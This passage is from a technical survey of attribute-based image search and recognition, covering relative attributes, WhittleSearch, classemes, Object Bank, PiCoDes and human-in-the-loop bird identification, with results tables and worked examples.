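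To train the ranking functions, the researchers had five Mechanical Turk workers compare each pair of photographs and kept the pairs on which most workers agreed. They also checked whether comparisons produce more consistent answers than ratings of single images. When they split the workers into two halves, the majority answers of the halves differed 22 percent of the time for single images rated on a three-point scale and 17 percent of the time for comparisons. This modest improvement supports the case for relative labels.

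On about 200 test pairs per collection, the resulting functions contradicted people's judgments 23 percent of the time for shoes, 33 percent for scenes and 30 percent for faces. Training on category orders raised the error to 26 percent for shoes and 39 percent for scenes, but lowered it slightly for faces, to 28 percent.

The search experiments used 14,658 shoe photographs with ten attributes, the scenes, and 772 of the faces. The program had to find a randomly chosen target image. Kovashka and colleagues measured how well its top 50 results agreed with an ideal ranking by similarity to the target, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table gives results for simulated users, whose reference images were either close to the target or a mixture of close and distant ones.

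| Collection | Close references: comparisons | Close references: similar/dissimilar | Mixed references: comparisons | Mixed references: similar/dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Faces | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Scenes | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Comparisons did better except for faces with mixed references. Marking another picture of the same person as similar gives the program a lot of information about identity, while a statement about bushy eyebrows does not. In one failed search, the program returned faces that fit the user's description but belonged to the wrong person.

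The simulated answers came from the program's own attribute scores. If the "formal" function measured dark leather, the simulated user's answers about "formal" would also be based on dark leather, and the search would still succeed. The ideal ranking had a related weakness, because the group fitted it to human judgments of similarity but built it partly from the same attribute scores.

Results from real people are therefore more informative. Workers made eight comparisons for each of 16 targets per collection. Attribute feedback did better on shoes and faces and about equally well on scenes, where people had trouble with attributes such as "perspective". It still did better on shoes when the search began with three descriptive keywords. But the workers could see the target photograph, which a shopper would have to picture from memory or imagination.

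The interface in the journal version of *WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2015) also showed users the images with the highest and lowest scores for each attribute, so that they could see what the score measured. This helps a search succeed even if the score doesn't quite match the attribute's name, because the user can adapt to the score. A successful search therefore doesn't prove that the name fits.

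### Letting the program choose the comparison

Users don't always make the most useful comparison. Someone looking for a low shoe may say that it is shorter on the leg than a boot, which is true of most shoes and so rules out few of them. In the journal version, the program can choose the question. The method resembles the twenty-questions game that other researchers used to identify bird species, but its questions ask for comparisons.

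For each attribute, the program sorts the collection and takes the image with the median score as a "pivot". It then asks whether the target has more of the attribute than the pivot, less, or the same amount. If the answer is "more", the next pivot for that attribute is the median of the upper half, and if it is "less", the median of the lower half. If the answer is "equally", the program stops asking about that attribute.

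Kovashka and colleagues tried the simple method of removing the half of the images that contradicted each answer, but it eliminated the target in about 93 percent of searches. Errors accumulate quickly with this method. If each answer has an independent one-in-four chance of contradicting the program's scores, the target survives ten answers only about 6 percent of the time.

The program therefore estimates the probability that image *i* is relevant by multiplying its probabilities of satisfying each answer so far:

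$$p_i = \prod_{t} P(\text{image } i \text{ satisfies answer } t)$$

A fitted curve converts the difference between two attribute scores into each of these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities has the same weakness as in FaceTracer, because some attributes don't provide independent evidence. For example, Kovashka and colleagues describe "sporty" and "feminine" as near-opposites.

To choose the next question, the program measures its uncertainty about the whole collection with entropy:

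$$H = -\sum_i \big[p_i\log p_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

An image contributes most to the entropy when its probability of being relevant is one half, and nothing when it is 0 or 1. For each attribute's current pivot, the program predicts how likely each of the three answers is, using the image it currently rates most relevant as a stand-in for the target. It then asks the question whose answer is expected to leave the lowest entropy. Choosing a question for the shoe collection took 0.05 seconds when the program considered only the pivots, compared with 656 seconds when it considered every image.

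With simulated users, the pivot method needed an average of 12 questions for shoes, 10 for scenes and 4 for faces to bring the target image into the top 40 results. Asking about the highest-ranked image and a random attribute took 21, 21 and 9 questions. In a live test on 1,000 shoes, separate judges checked whether the top ten results included one "very similar" to the target. Such a result appeared after an average of 1.9 questions with the pivot method and 3.15 with the other method.

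Kovashka and colleagues also compared questions chosen by the system with comparisons chosen by workers, using 20 shoe searches, each done by five workers. Answering the system's questions took less time, but the target usually ended up ranked slightly lower. Workers were more confident about comparisons they had picked themselves, probably because they picked obvious ones. In *Compare and Contrast*, Chen and Grauman (2018) later trained a model to predict which differences people notice first in a pair of images, and used those predictions to improve search.

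### Explaining a mistake to a classifier

*Attributes for Classifier Feedback* (Parkash and Parikh, 2012) used comparisons to train classifiers. Normally, a person who corrects a classifier gives one label for one image. In this method, the classifier shows an image with its predicted label, and a person who rejects the label also explains what is wrong.

Biswas and Parikh (2013), in *Simultaneous Active Learning of Classifiers & Attributes via Relative Feedback*, illustrate this with a photograph that the classifier has labeled "forest". The person answers that the scene is too open to be a forest. The program then finds all unlabeled images that its "openness" function ranks as more open than this one and uses them as negative examples of forests, so one explanation can provide many labels. If the person instead confirms the prediction, the program also learns that the image belongs to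 no other category.

Biswas and Parikh report that this improves classification more than labels alone, but they object that the method requires attribute models trained in advance, treats all the new negative examples as equally likely to be correct, and doesn't choose intelligently which image to ask about. Treating the negative examples alike is a serious limitation because a scene that ranks just above the query could easily be there by mistake, while an open beach is a much safer negative example. Their own version trains the attribute models and the classifiers together.

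"Openness" affects the classifier only through its training labels, so a wrong openness function can harm training. Editing the openness score after training may not change the predicted label, as with attributes used only as extra training targets.

### Pairs too close to call

A ranking function assigns every image a real number, so it almost always ranks one of two images higher, even when people can see no difference. A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference a person can reliably perceive. Pivot questions are designed so that each answer tends to bring the next pivot closer to the target's score, which brings the comparisons closer to this limit. The questions that would narrow the search further are then the hardest for people to answer.

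The similar pairs in Parikh and Grauman's training objective help by pulling the scores of near-equal images together. The later version of WhittleSearch also estimates the probability of an "equally" answer, but only from the size of the gap between two scores. It treats a gap of 0.1 between two flat shoes the same as a gap of 0.1 between two stilettos, although people may well notice an extra half centimeter of heel on a flat shoe and miss it on a stiletto.

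Yu and Grauman developed a method for images that are hard to tell apart on an attribute. *Deep Relative Attributes* (Souri, Noury and Adeli, 2015) describes it as a local Bayesian model, which estimates probabilities from training examples similar to the pair being compared. The threshold for "no visible difference" can then vary from one kind of image to another.

People's vocabulary also changes when the differences are small. *Semantic Jitter* (2016) asked workers to describe subtle differences between similar shoes. The ten words it selected from the most frequent answers include "colorful" and "open", but also "comfort", "durable" and "supportive". A photograph gives only indirect evidence of comfort, so even a function that predicts these answers well can measure only how comfortable a shoe looks. People can also disagree about what a word means. *Attribute Adaptation for Personalized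 Image Search* (Kovashka and Grauman, 2013) adapted models to individual users who had different ideas of "formal".

A single set of weights also works poorly when an attribute looks different from one category to another. A thick sole might make a sneaker look sportier but have no such effect on a sandal. Souri and colleagues describe another method by Yu and Grauman that learns only from training comparisons analogous to the new pair. It would compare two sandals mainly using what it learned from other sandals, so the visual evidence for "sporty" can vary. However, scores from separate local functions don't necessarily share a scale, which makes it harder to sort a whole collection in advance, as WhittleSearch does.

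Category averages can also hide exceptions. Pumps usually have higher heels than clogs, but Kovashka and colleagues found a pump with a lower heel than one of the clogs. When an attribute varies this much within a category, individual photographs need their own labels.

### Learned features and text-modified search

Early work on relative attributes used features such as GIST, which can easily miss a small detail of a shoe. Souri and colleagues used a convolutional network instead. They started from VGG-16, a network already trained to classify photographs, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a ranking score, and trained a separate copy for each attribute.

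The network processes both images in a training pair and converts the difference between their scores into a probability that the first ranks higher:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The target *t* is 1 if the first image has more of the attribute, 0 if it has less, and 0.5 if the two are equal. Training adjusts the whole network, including the filters that compute the features, to reduce the loss −*t* log *p*ᵢⱼ − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ). If the first image scores 2 higher than the second, *p*ᵢⱼ is 0.88. The loss is then about 0.13 if the first image has more of the attribute, but 1.13 if people judged the pair equal. For an equal pair, the loss is lowest when the scores are identical.

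Souri and colleagues reported more accurate rankings than earlier methods on several collections, including pairs of shoes that people found hard to distinguish. Their model still learned one score per attribute from people's comparisons, and that score could track something other than the named property. As a partial check, the group produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. A map for "smiling" that highlighted the hair, for example, would be a reason to doubt the score.

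Researchers now study requests such as "like this, but more formal" under the name composed image retrieval, where the query is a reference picture plus a written change. A typical system uses networks trained on images and text to combine the picture and the phrase into a single list of numbers, then returns the images whose lists are closest. Users can ask for changes that no designer anticipated, such as "with the buckle from a riding boot". But the individual numbers have no names, and there is usually no separate "formal" score that a user could inspect or correct.

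Vision-language models, which process images and text together, still have difficulty with small differences. *DiffSpot* (2026) tests them by asking for the differences between two screenshots of a web page, varying which property changes and by how much. It notes that earlier benchmarks had shown that these models can struggle with fine visual details. *Same or Not?* (2025) introduces 561,000 image pairs for training models to judge whether two similar pictures show the same object. Neither paper measures search directly, but a system that overlooks a small difference between two shoes will have trouble finding a slightly more formal one.

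## Image descriptors made of classifier scores

The attribute systems for faces and shoes used properties that researchers had picked for the task. Around 2010, two groups instead started with categories that already had names and pictures. They trained a classifier or detector for each category and used the scores to describe any image for any later task. A fixed collection of these is called a classifier bank. It produces a long list of scores for each photograph, with names such as "sailboat" or "swimmer". A simple classifier then learns new categories from these scores alone, which makes the design a strict but very wide bottleneck.

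Two groups used classifier scores to describe images but disagreed about whether to treat each score as evidence of the category its classifier was named after. In *Object Bank*, Li, Su and colleagues expanded their scheme for describing scenes with about 200 object detectors. They treated each score as evidence that the named object appeared at a certain place and size. In *Efficient Object Category Recognition Using Classemes*, Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon (2010) used the term "classeme" for the score of one pre-trained category classifier, used as one entry of a general image descriptor. They used the category names mainly to collect training pictures, and accepted that a classifier might measure something other than its category as long as the measurement was useful.

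### A duck made of swimmers and bomber planes

Torresani and colleagues wanted to search millions of images for a category that nobody had in mind when the database was built. The user supplies a few example pictures, and the program finds more. The most accurate classifiers of the time were too slow for this. One of the best, LP-β, trains a separate kernel SVM on each type of low-level feature and then learns how much weight to give each SVM. Like the RBF classifiers used for faces, these SVMs compare each new image with the training images. Here the training images arrive only with the query, so the program can't make the comparisons in advance.

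Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon (2014), in *Classemes*, describe running slow classifiers trained on other categories beforehand and storing the scores. They started with the 2,832 concepts in a larger version of the LSCOM video vocabulary and removed abstract groupings and near-duplicates, which left 2,659. For each name, they used the first 150 results from Bing's image search as positive examples, without checking whether the pictures fit. For negative examples, they used one random picture from each of the other 2,658 categories. They then trained one LP-β classifier per category on 13 sets of features, including GIST, edge histograms and SIFT.

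Write φ*₁*(*x*), φ*₂*(*x*) and so on for the resulting scores. To learn a new category, the program only has to find one weight per score:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{c} w_c\,\varphi_c(x)$$

This is an ordinary linear classifier, which the program can train in seconds and run very quickly on stored scores.

In Torresani and colleagues' main example, the new category is "duck", and the five highly weighted classemes are "body of water", "swimmer", "bomber plane", "walking" and "straight". Some of these have no obvious connection to ducks. The researchers describe category recognizers of the time as "essentially quite dumb". They suggest that the "swimmer" classifier mostly detects the texture of water, while "bomber plane" is partly tuned to C-shaped curves like an airplane's nose and perhaps to the V shapes at its wings and tail. After looking at the training pictures, they guess that "walking" stands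 for an upside-down V outdoors and "straight" for clutter and faces.

These were guesses, but if they are right, a user who corrects the scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a duck scores 0.8 for "body of water", 0.6 for "swimmer" and 0.4 for "bomber plane", that each score has a weight of 1, and that the program answers "duck" when the total is above 1. The total is 1.8, so the program answers correctly. A user who sees no swimmer and no bomber then changes both of those scores to −1. The total falls to −1.2, and the program no longer answers "duck". The corrections were true of the picture, but the weights had been fitted to scores that reflected water texture and curves.

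For the same reason, classemes are a poor basis for recognizing a category from a written description, the way Lampert and colleagues recognized animals. A person describing a duck would not mention a bomber plane, so the weights have to be learned from example images.

### What the Caltech-256 results measure

Caltech-256 is a benchmark of about 30,000 photographs, usually of a single centered object, in 256 categories. Random guessing would be right about 0.4 percent of the time. With 30 training images per category, a linear SVM on 1,500 classemes reached 36 percent accuracy, while LP-β, trained directly on the same low-level features, reached 42 percent. Torresani and colleagues had expected some loss because the classemes' kernels were tuned to the LSCOM categories rather than to Caltech-256's.

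In return, training was much faster. With five images per category, it took about 9 minutes, compared with more than 23 hours for LP-β. The 2010 abstract reports the 36 percent accuracy alongside a size of 200 bytes per image, but that accuracy comes from scores stored at full precision. Keeping only the sign of each of the 1,500 scores takes 187.5 bytes per image, compared with about 23 kilobytes for LP-β, and lowers accuracy by a further two to four percentage points.

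Storing only the sign of each classifier score made very large searches practical. In a test on about 10 million ImageNet images, the program learned each query category from ten positive examples and ranked the whole collection in about 30 seconds. On average, more than three of the top ten results were correct.

A linear SVM trained on classemes was more than twice as accurate on Caltech-256 as one trained directly on the low-level features, so the intermediate classifiers clearly helped. But two possible explanations for the gain don't depend on the classemes' names. Each classeme is a nonlinear function of the features, which lets the final linear classifier draw boundaries it couldn't draw using the features directly. The classemes also add information learned from nearly 400,000 extra web images.

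Twenty-eight Caltech-256 categories were also classemes, so the bank might have done well because it already included classifiers for some test categories. As a control, Torresani and colleagues removed the overlapping classemes and found performance "essentially unchanged", although they didn't publish the figures. The bank therefore probably didn't depend on having a classifier for the test category itself. The control provides little evidence about whether the remaining scores matched their names, since a bank without "duck" could recognize ducks from an accurate "body of water" score or an inaccurate "swimmer" score. The group left open whether classemes contain any semantic information.

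### Object Bank

Li and colleagues put much more effort into making each output match its name. They ranked objects by their frequency in several large image collections and kept about 200 that were common in all of them. They trained each detector on 100 to 200 images in which people had drawn a box around the object. For compact objects such as cars and tables, they used part-based detectors, which score how well an image window matches the outlines of the whole object and its parts. For materials such as sky and sand, they used a texture classifier.

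Each detector scans the image at 12 scales and produces a response map at each one. The program divides each map into cells in three ways, as a single cell, a two-by-two grid and a four-by-four grid, and records the highest response in each of the 21 cells. One entry might be the strongest response to a small sailboat in the upper left quarter. With 200 detectors, the full list has 200 × 12 × 21 = 50,400 numbers. The experiments apparently used slightly fewer detectors, since the reported length of 44,604 corresponds to 177. The journal version of *Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2013) also gives 177.

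A scene benchmark may have fewer than a hundred training images per category, so fitting tens of thousands of weights risks learning accidents of those images. Li and colleagues dealt with this through group sparsity. Let β*ⱼ* be the 252 weights that belong to object *j*, one for each combination of scale and cell. Training chooses the weights to

$$\text{minimize}\quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\beta; x_i, y_i) + \lambda\sum_{j}\lVert\beta_j\rVert_2$$

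where *L* measures the error on training image *i*, *m* is the number of images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for an object is the length of its weight vector, without the square used in an SVM. If "sailboat" has a single nonzero weight of 3, it costs 3. A second sailboat weight of 4 raises the cost to √(9 + 16) = 5, an increase of only 2, while a weight of 4 for an object not yet in use would cost the full 4. The cheapest solution therefore concentrates the weights on a few objects and sets all 252 weights of many others to exactly zero.

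On photographs of sports events, discarding three quarters of the numbers in the descriptor lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. The remaining numbers came from at most 45 objects. The selected objects often made sense for the scene. In a separate set of nine scene categories, "sailboat", "boat" and "sky" had high weights for sailing scenes, and the weights of "cloud" for beaches were mostly in the upper half of the image. The beach classifier also kept a weight for "fork", perhaps as evidence against a beach.

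Li and colleagues applied plain logistic regression to Object Bank features and compared the results with the best earlier ones on three benchmarks. MIT Indoor has 15,620 photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene. UIUC-Sports has eight kinds of event, such as polo and rowing, and 15-Scene consists mostly of general views such as coasts and streets.

| Benchmark | Best earlier result | Object Bank |
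|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoor | 26% | 37.6% |
| UIUC-Sports | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| 15-Scene | 81.1% | 80.9% |

The gain is largest for indoor scenes. Li and colleagues explain that a living room and a bedroom have similar overall textures but contain different objects in different arrangements. The later version supports the point about arrangement, since accuracy on MIT Indoor fell from 42.6 percent with all 21 cells to 36.2 percent when the program kept only each detector's highest response over the whole image. On UIUC-Sports the difference was less than a percentage point, presumably because a horse suggests polo wherever it appears in the image.

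The Object Bank paper compared its descriptor with classemes on Caltech-256 and reported 39 percent accuracy for Object Bank and 36 percent for classemes. It attributed the difference to the locations and meanings of objects, and objected that the classeme vocabulary included concepts such as "able-minded" that don't correspond to anything visible. The objection is fair, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning. Object Bank also used about 30 times as many numbers per image, its training images had hand-drawn boxes, and its final classifier took 5 hours to train instead of 9 minutes. Any of these differences could account for the three-point gap.

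Action Bank, which Sadanand and Corso introduced in 2012, extended the approach to video. It describes a clip by the responses of many pre-trained action detectors, and a linear SVM classifies the clip from those responses.

### Detectors with random weights

High accuracy on these benchmarks can't show that the detectors' names are right, because the final classifier never uses the names. Swapping the labels "sailboat" and "microwave" would leave every prediction unchanged. Testing the names requires experiments that change the detectors or check their responses against the image.

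Li and colleagues built a "pseudo" object bank with the same structure of detectors, scales and cells, but replaced the detectors' learned weights with random ones. A random detector still responds more strongly to some arrangements of edges than to others, so its responses contain information about the image, but they don't correspond to any named object. The trained bank did significantly better than the random one.

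However, the random bank also did "reasonably well", in the words of the 2013 version. Li and colleagues show its accuracy on UIUC-Sports only as a bar in a chart whose axis starts at 67 percent, so it presumably scored at least that. Guessing among the eight events would give 12.5 percent. Much of the accuracy on this benchmark therefore doesn't require trained detectors. The rest comes from training on objects, but that doesn't prove the detectors are detecting the objects they are named after. A "sailboat" detector, for example, could be detecting white triangles against a plain background.

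Li and colleagues looked for the single random detector that best separated images with sailboats from other sports images. Its response maps were high almost everywhere except on the sailboat. With so many random detectors, one was likely to be useful by chance, and a classifier can use a low response as easily as a high one. If someone had labeled this detector's output "sailboat" because of its accuracy, a user who relied on the map to find the boat would have looked in the wrong places.

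Trained detectors may also respond to things other than the objects they are named for. In 2013, Li and colleagues classified the sports events using one detector at a time. Most single detectors were right 40 to 60 percent of the time, three to five times the rate of guessing. The bank includes detectors for household appliances such as stoves and dishwashers, which rarely appear at a polo match, so these detectors were probably responding to something else. The detectors that found their own objects most reliably also did not tend to be the most useful for classification. Li and colleagues suggest that some well-detected objects may have no connection with sports. That is plausible, but it also means that we can infer little about a detector's accuracy from its usefulness.

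In a comparison reported only in a footnote, the group described each image by the locations and scores of detected objects instead of the full response maps. Accuracy on 15-Scene was 62 percent, compared with 80.9 percent for the full bank. The footnote lists 25.1 percent for UIUC-Sports and 54 percent for MIT Indoor. These two figures appear to be swapped, but with the order corrected they are also well below the full bank's results. Some of the loss may come from the change of format. But the full maps also record weak responses in places where no detector would report an object, and the final classifier evidently made good use of them. A weak "sailboat" response to a patch of wall doesn't mean that a sailboat is there, and such responses are a likely source of leakage.

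### What correct names would achieve

Other experiments support Li and colleagues' view that objects are a good vocabulary for scenes. When human labels of the objects replaced the detectors' outputs, a classifier sorted images into nine scene categories with 90 percent accuracy. On UIUC-Sports, a linear SVM given the names of the objects in each image reached 100 percent accuracy.

These figures show that a vocabulary of object names, if applied correctly, would be enough for an excellent classifier. On UIUC-Sports, the later version of Object Bank reached about 82 percent accuracy with a linear classifier, 18 points below the result for true labels. Part of that gap may come from objects that people labeled but Object Bank had no detector for. The rest must come from detectors that missed objects, reported absent ones or gave unreliable scores.

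Part-based detectors found objects more accurately than simpler ones based on HOG features, and the bank built from part-based detectors also classified scenes more accurately. A custom bank used 25 detectors trained on the sports photographs themselves, for objects such as oars, mallets and wickets. It outperformed the general bank with a seventh as many numbers. Its "sailboat" detector also located sailboats better than the one trained on ImageNet pictures.

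This is the best evidence in either paper that a descriptor can have accurate names and also support accurate predictions. However, the custom detectors were trained on the same kind of photograph as the test images, so a detector trained on rowing pictures may have learned what water and boathouses look like in this collection, as well as what an oar looks like. Covering the named object in each test image would show whether the score depends on it. If the "oar" score stayed high with the oar covered, the name would be wrong even though the score was useful.

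The custom bank, whose outputs were named objects, reached 84.54 percent at best. By 2011, four methods without named outputs had reached between 79.37 and 85.7 percent on the same benchmark by learning new features from low-level measurements, so high accuracy there did not require named objects.

### Giving up the names

If the names don't matter for accuracy, a designer can drop them and train the outputs directly to be useful. Bergamo, Torresani and Fitzgibbon, in *PICODES*, did this in 2011. They objected that earlier systems trained each attribute separately, and that the results "just so-happen" to work well as features for something else. In PiCoDes, short for "picture codes", each output is a single bit:

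$$h_c(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } a_c\cdot x > 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Here *x* is a list of numbers computed from low-level features, and the weights *a_c* determine what the bit measures. Training chooses these weights together with the linear classifiers that use the bits:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \sum_{k}\Big\{\tfrac12\lVert w_k\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i}\ell\big[y_{ik}\,(b_k + w_k\cdot h(x_i))\big]\Big\}$$

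The label *y_ik* is 1 if image *i* belongs to training category *k* and −1 otherwise. The function ℓ measures the shortfall from a margin of 1, as in an ordinary SVM. Since a bit jumps from 0 to 1, the program can't adjust everything smoothly at once. Instead, it trains the classifiers with the bits fixed, then fixes the classifiers and updates the bits one at a time using a smoother approximation of the error, and repeats both steps.

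Bergamo and colleagues trained on images from 2,659 ImageNet categories, with 30 pictures each, and excluded categories whose names matched those in Caltech-256. Training uses the category names only as the final labels, and no one specifies what any bit should mean. When the group sorted pictures by the score behind a single bit, those at the same extreme often shared a shape, texture or color pattern. People might be able to describe some of these patterns afterward, but nothing in the training ensures that a bit matches a description.

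With ten training images per category on Caltech-256, 2,048-bit PiCoDes gave 30.5 percent accuracy, slightly more than LP-β's 29.7 percent on the same low-level features. For a more informative comparison, Bergamo and colleagues retrained classemes on the same ImageNet categories and features, then selected the most useful ones to match the length of the code. PiCoDes did better at every length they tried. With 512 bits, it reached 22.41 percent, while classemes reached only 20.4 percent even with five times as many training images.

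When a fixed number of bits must describe the image, requiring each bit to stand for one category lowers accuracy by about two points. This doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost if the names were accurate, because the classemes may not have matched their names. Bergamo and colleagues still started from hand-designed features, whereas the convolutional networks that later did better on the same benchmarks learned the features as well.

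PiCoDes took weeks to train at its largest size. *Methods for efficient object categorization, detection, scene recognition, and image search* (Bergamo, 2014) describes a method that is easier to scale. It starts with a separate classifier for each of 8,000 ImageNet categories and counts how often these classifiers mistake one category for another. It then splits the categories into two groups, keeping those it often confuses together, and splits each group the same way until every group contains a single category. At each split, a new classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. Bergamo calls these groups meta-classes. One grouped lanterns, electric lamps and hurricane lamps with perfume, presumably because perfume bottles look like lamps.

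A meta-class is partway between a named output and an unnamed one. A person can list its members, but "lamp or perfume bottle" isn't a concept anyone would have chosen. Bergamo tested the meta-classes on a 1,000-category ImageNet benchmark whose categories were not among the 8,000. The 7,232 meta-class outputs from the tree gave 33.87 percent accuracy, compared with 30.64 percent for the 8,000 single-category outputs. Adding the single-category outputs, which have ordinary names, to the meta-class outputs raised accuracy by almost three points, to 36.71 percent.

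Bergamo also built a descriptor from ImageNet's hierarchy, in which people had grouped categories by meaning. Its 1,528 outputs reached 18.37 percent, while random sets of 1,528 outputs from the combined descriptor averaged 21.14 percent. He concluded that groups based on visual similarity work better than groups based on meaning. However, about half the outputs in the random sets would have been single-category classifiers, so the test compared human groupings with a mixture of learned groups and named categories. A fairer test would draw all 1,528 outputs from the learned groups.

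## Recognition with attribute questions answered by people

A classifier can use a "bomber plane" score to find ducks because no person has to interpret the score. When people supply the attribute values, they need to understand what each attribute means. Branson, Wah and colleagues (2010) built a bird identification system around such attributes in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*. Most people can say whether a bird's belly is white, though few can identify a pied-billed grebe. Programs of the time were poor at recognizing belly color but could easily store which species have white bellies. The system therefore estimates the species from a photograph, asks the user about a visible attribute, updates its estimate and asks again, as in twenty questions.

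The vision program predicts species directly from the image and doesn't have to detect any attributes, so the attribute values come entirely from the user. The system therefore combines the user's answers with image information that bypasses the attributes. Almost any classifier can serve as the vision program, as long as it gives a probability for each species.

### One round of questions

Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, combined the 2010 system with later work and set out the mathematics in full. The update after each answer is

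$$p(c\mid x,u)\;\propto\;p(u\mid c)\;p(c\mid x)$$

where *c* is a species, *x* is the image and *u* stands for the answers so far. The last factor is the vision program's estimate. The factor *p*(*u* | *c*) is the probability that people give these answers for species *c*, and with several answers it is a product of one factor per answer.

The formula assumes that, for a given species, an answer does not depend on the photograph or on the other answers. Branson and colleagues consider this reasonable if a species always has the same attributes and people can see past differences in pose and lighting. Some photographs break the assumption. In one failure, a tightly cropped picture of a parakeet auklet led the user to give the wrong belly pattern.

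User error enters through *p*(*u* | *c*), which the program estimates from answers that Mechanical Turk workers gave for the training photographs. If *m* out of *n* answers for a species were "yes", and *q* is the share of "yes" answers over all species, the estimate is

$$p(\text{yes}\mid c)=\frac{\beta q+m}{\beta+n}$$

with β set to 4. This is the same as adding four imaginary answers at the overall rate, which keeps a species with few answers from getting an extreme estimate. With invented numbers, if 24 of 30 answers for one species were "yes" and the overall share is 0.2, the estimate is 24.8/34, or 0.73.

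As with the "male" score in face verification, an answer has to be consistent to be useful in this calculation, but it doesn't have to be true. If most people call a buff-colored species "brown", the answer "brown" becomes evidence for that species.

Workers also marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". They were sure about the crown color of an ivory gull but not about its legs, and a poor photograph of a whip-poor-will got many guesses. The counting formula above leaves out certainty. One way to include it is to treat "red, definitely" and "red, guessing" as different answers, each with its own frequency for each species. People who are guessing presumably give similar answers whatever the species, so their answers would change the estimate very little.

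Like the later version of WhittleSearch, the program asks the question that is expected to reduce entropy the most, here computed over species. The expected information gain of question *j* is

$$IG_j = H(c\mid x,u)-\sum_{a}p(a\mid x,u)\,H(c\mid x,u,a),\qquad H=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

where *a* runs over the possible answers.

Suppose the photograph shows a red-winged blackbird with its shoulder in shadow, and only three species are possible. The numbers in this example are invented.

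| Species | Estimate from image | Chance of "yes" to "red shoulder?" | Estimate × chance of "no" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.66 |
| Red-winged blackbird | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.08 |
| Grackle | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.190 | 0.26 |

The entropy is 1.49 bits at the start. Asking "Is the shoulder red?" would reduce it to an average of 1.05 bits, a gain of 0.43 bits. The chance of a "yes" to "Is the eye yellow?" is 0.7 for the grackle and 0.1 for the other two, so asking that would gain only 0.21 bits. The program therefore asks about the shoulder, and the user, misled by the shadow, answers "no". The last column shows each product in the fourth column divided by their total of 0.725.

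The blackbird's probability drops to 0.08, but it remains a candidate. Suppose the program next asks whether the bird is small, and the chance of "yes" is 0.8 for the blackbird, 0.2 for the grackle and 0.05 for the crow. If the user says "yes", the blackbird's probability rises to 0.44, making it the most likely species. A program that treated every answer as certain would have eliminated the blackbird after the first question.

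The example also shows a problem with the independence assumption. The vision program may have rated the crow as more likely because of the same shadow that misled the user. The formula multiplies the two estimates as if they were independent, so it counts the shadow's effect twice.

### The bird photographs and the first results

The group needed a dataset that was hard for both people and programs, so it made one from 6,033 photographs of 200 closely related bird species. Hays's lecture slides *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* give the main results and describe 25 questions covering 288 attributes, which the group took from the online field guide whatbird.com.

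| Information used | Accuracy | Average questions to identify a bird |
|---|---|---|
| Vision alone | 19% | none asked |
| Answers alone | 66% | 11.11 |
| Both | 69% | 6.43 |

Accuracy was measured after the program had asked a fixed number of questions and given its best guess. The question counts come from a separate test, in which the simulated user stopped the program as soon as the right species came up. Adding computer vision raised accuracy by only three percentage points but cut the number of questions by 42 percent. This makes sense because a long series of answers leaves little for a weak vision program to add, while even a rough first estimate can make many questions unnecessary. Hays asks whether going from 11 questions to 6 matters much in practice, and points out that the results assume users always recognize the correct species when they see it.

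Koh and colleagues later used the extended version of the dataset, CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds). Workers labeled each photograph with the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes in 29 groups, such as belly color. In a small test, expert birders identified about 93 percent of the birds from single photographs, without the song, behavior and location they would normally also use.

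### Clicks on body parts

In 2011, Catherine Wah and other members of the group added a second kind of question, asking the user to click on a body part such as the beak. The click supplies a location rather than an attribute. It helps the vision program find the bird and measure color and texture in the right places.

The 2014 version starts with detectors that estimate the position of each part, and it links neighboring parts by the typical distances between them. It treats a click as a noisy measurement that follows a bell curve around the part's true position, and it learned the width of each part's curve from more than 26,000 clicks on that part. Because the parts are linked, a click on the breast can also correct the estimated position of the belly. The program then takes new measurements at the corrected positions and recalculates the species probabilities.

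Clicks are usually quicker than attribute questions, so counting questions no longer measures the user's effort fairly. Branson and colleagues instead had the system choose the question with the highest information gain per expected second. They tested this rule and the rest of the system in simulations that replayed workers' recorded answers and response times.

| Version | Average seconds per bird |
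|---|---|
| Full system | 20.53 |
| Without clicks | 23.06 |
| Yes-or-no questions only | 27.59 |
| Full system, ignoring time per question | 32.52 |
| Full system, random questions | 42.27 |
| Without computer vision | 76.66 |

The 2011 system had needed 58.4 seconds. The program usually asked for a click first or not at all, probably because one click is enough to correct the most damaging errors in locating the bird.

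Another simulation left out computer vision to test the model of user error. If people always gave the answers listed for the species, eight yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify any of the 200 birds. With the workers' real answers, a program built on that assumption never got above about 20 percent accuracy, because one inconsistent answer permanently ruled out the right species. When the program used the learned answer frequencies instead, its accuracy kept rising as it asked more questions, though it needed many more than eight.

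### Attributes as a bottleneck for the same birds

Branson and colleagues also tested fully automatic programs on the birds, which directly measures how much a named bottleneck reduced accuracy. All the programs located the parts first and used the same features. One that trained a separate classifier for each attribute and identified species from the classifiers' scores alone was right between 28 and 29 percent of the time. Training the attribute classifiers together to improve species accuracy raised this to 43.4 percent. A program that predicted species directly reached 53.4 percent, and one that combined direct prediction with the attributes reached 56.5 percent.

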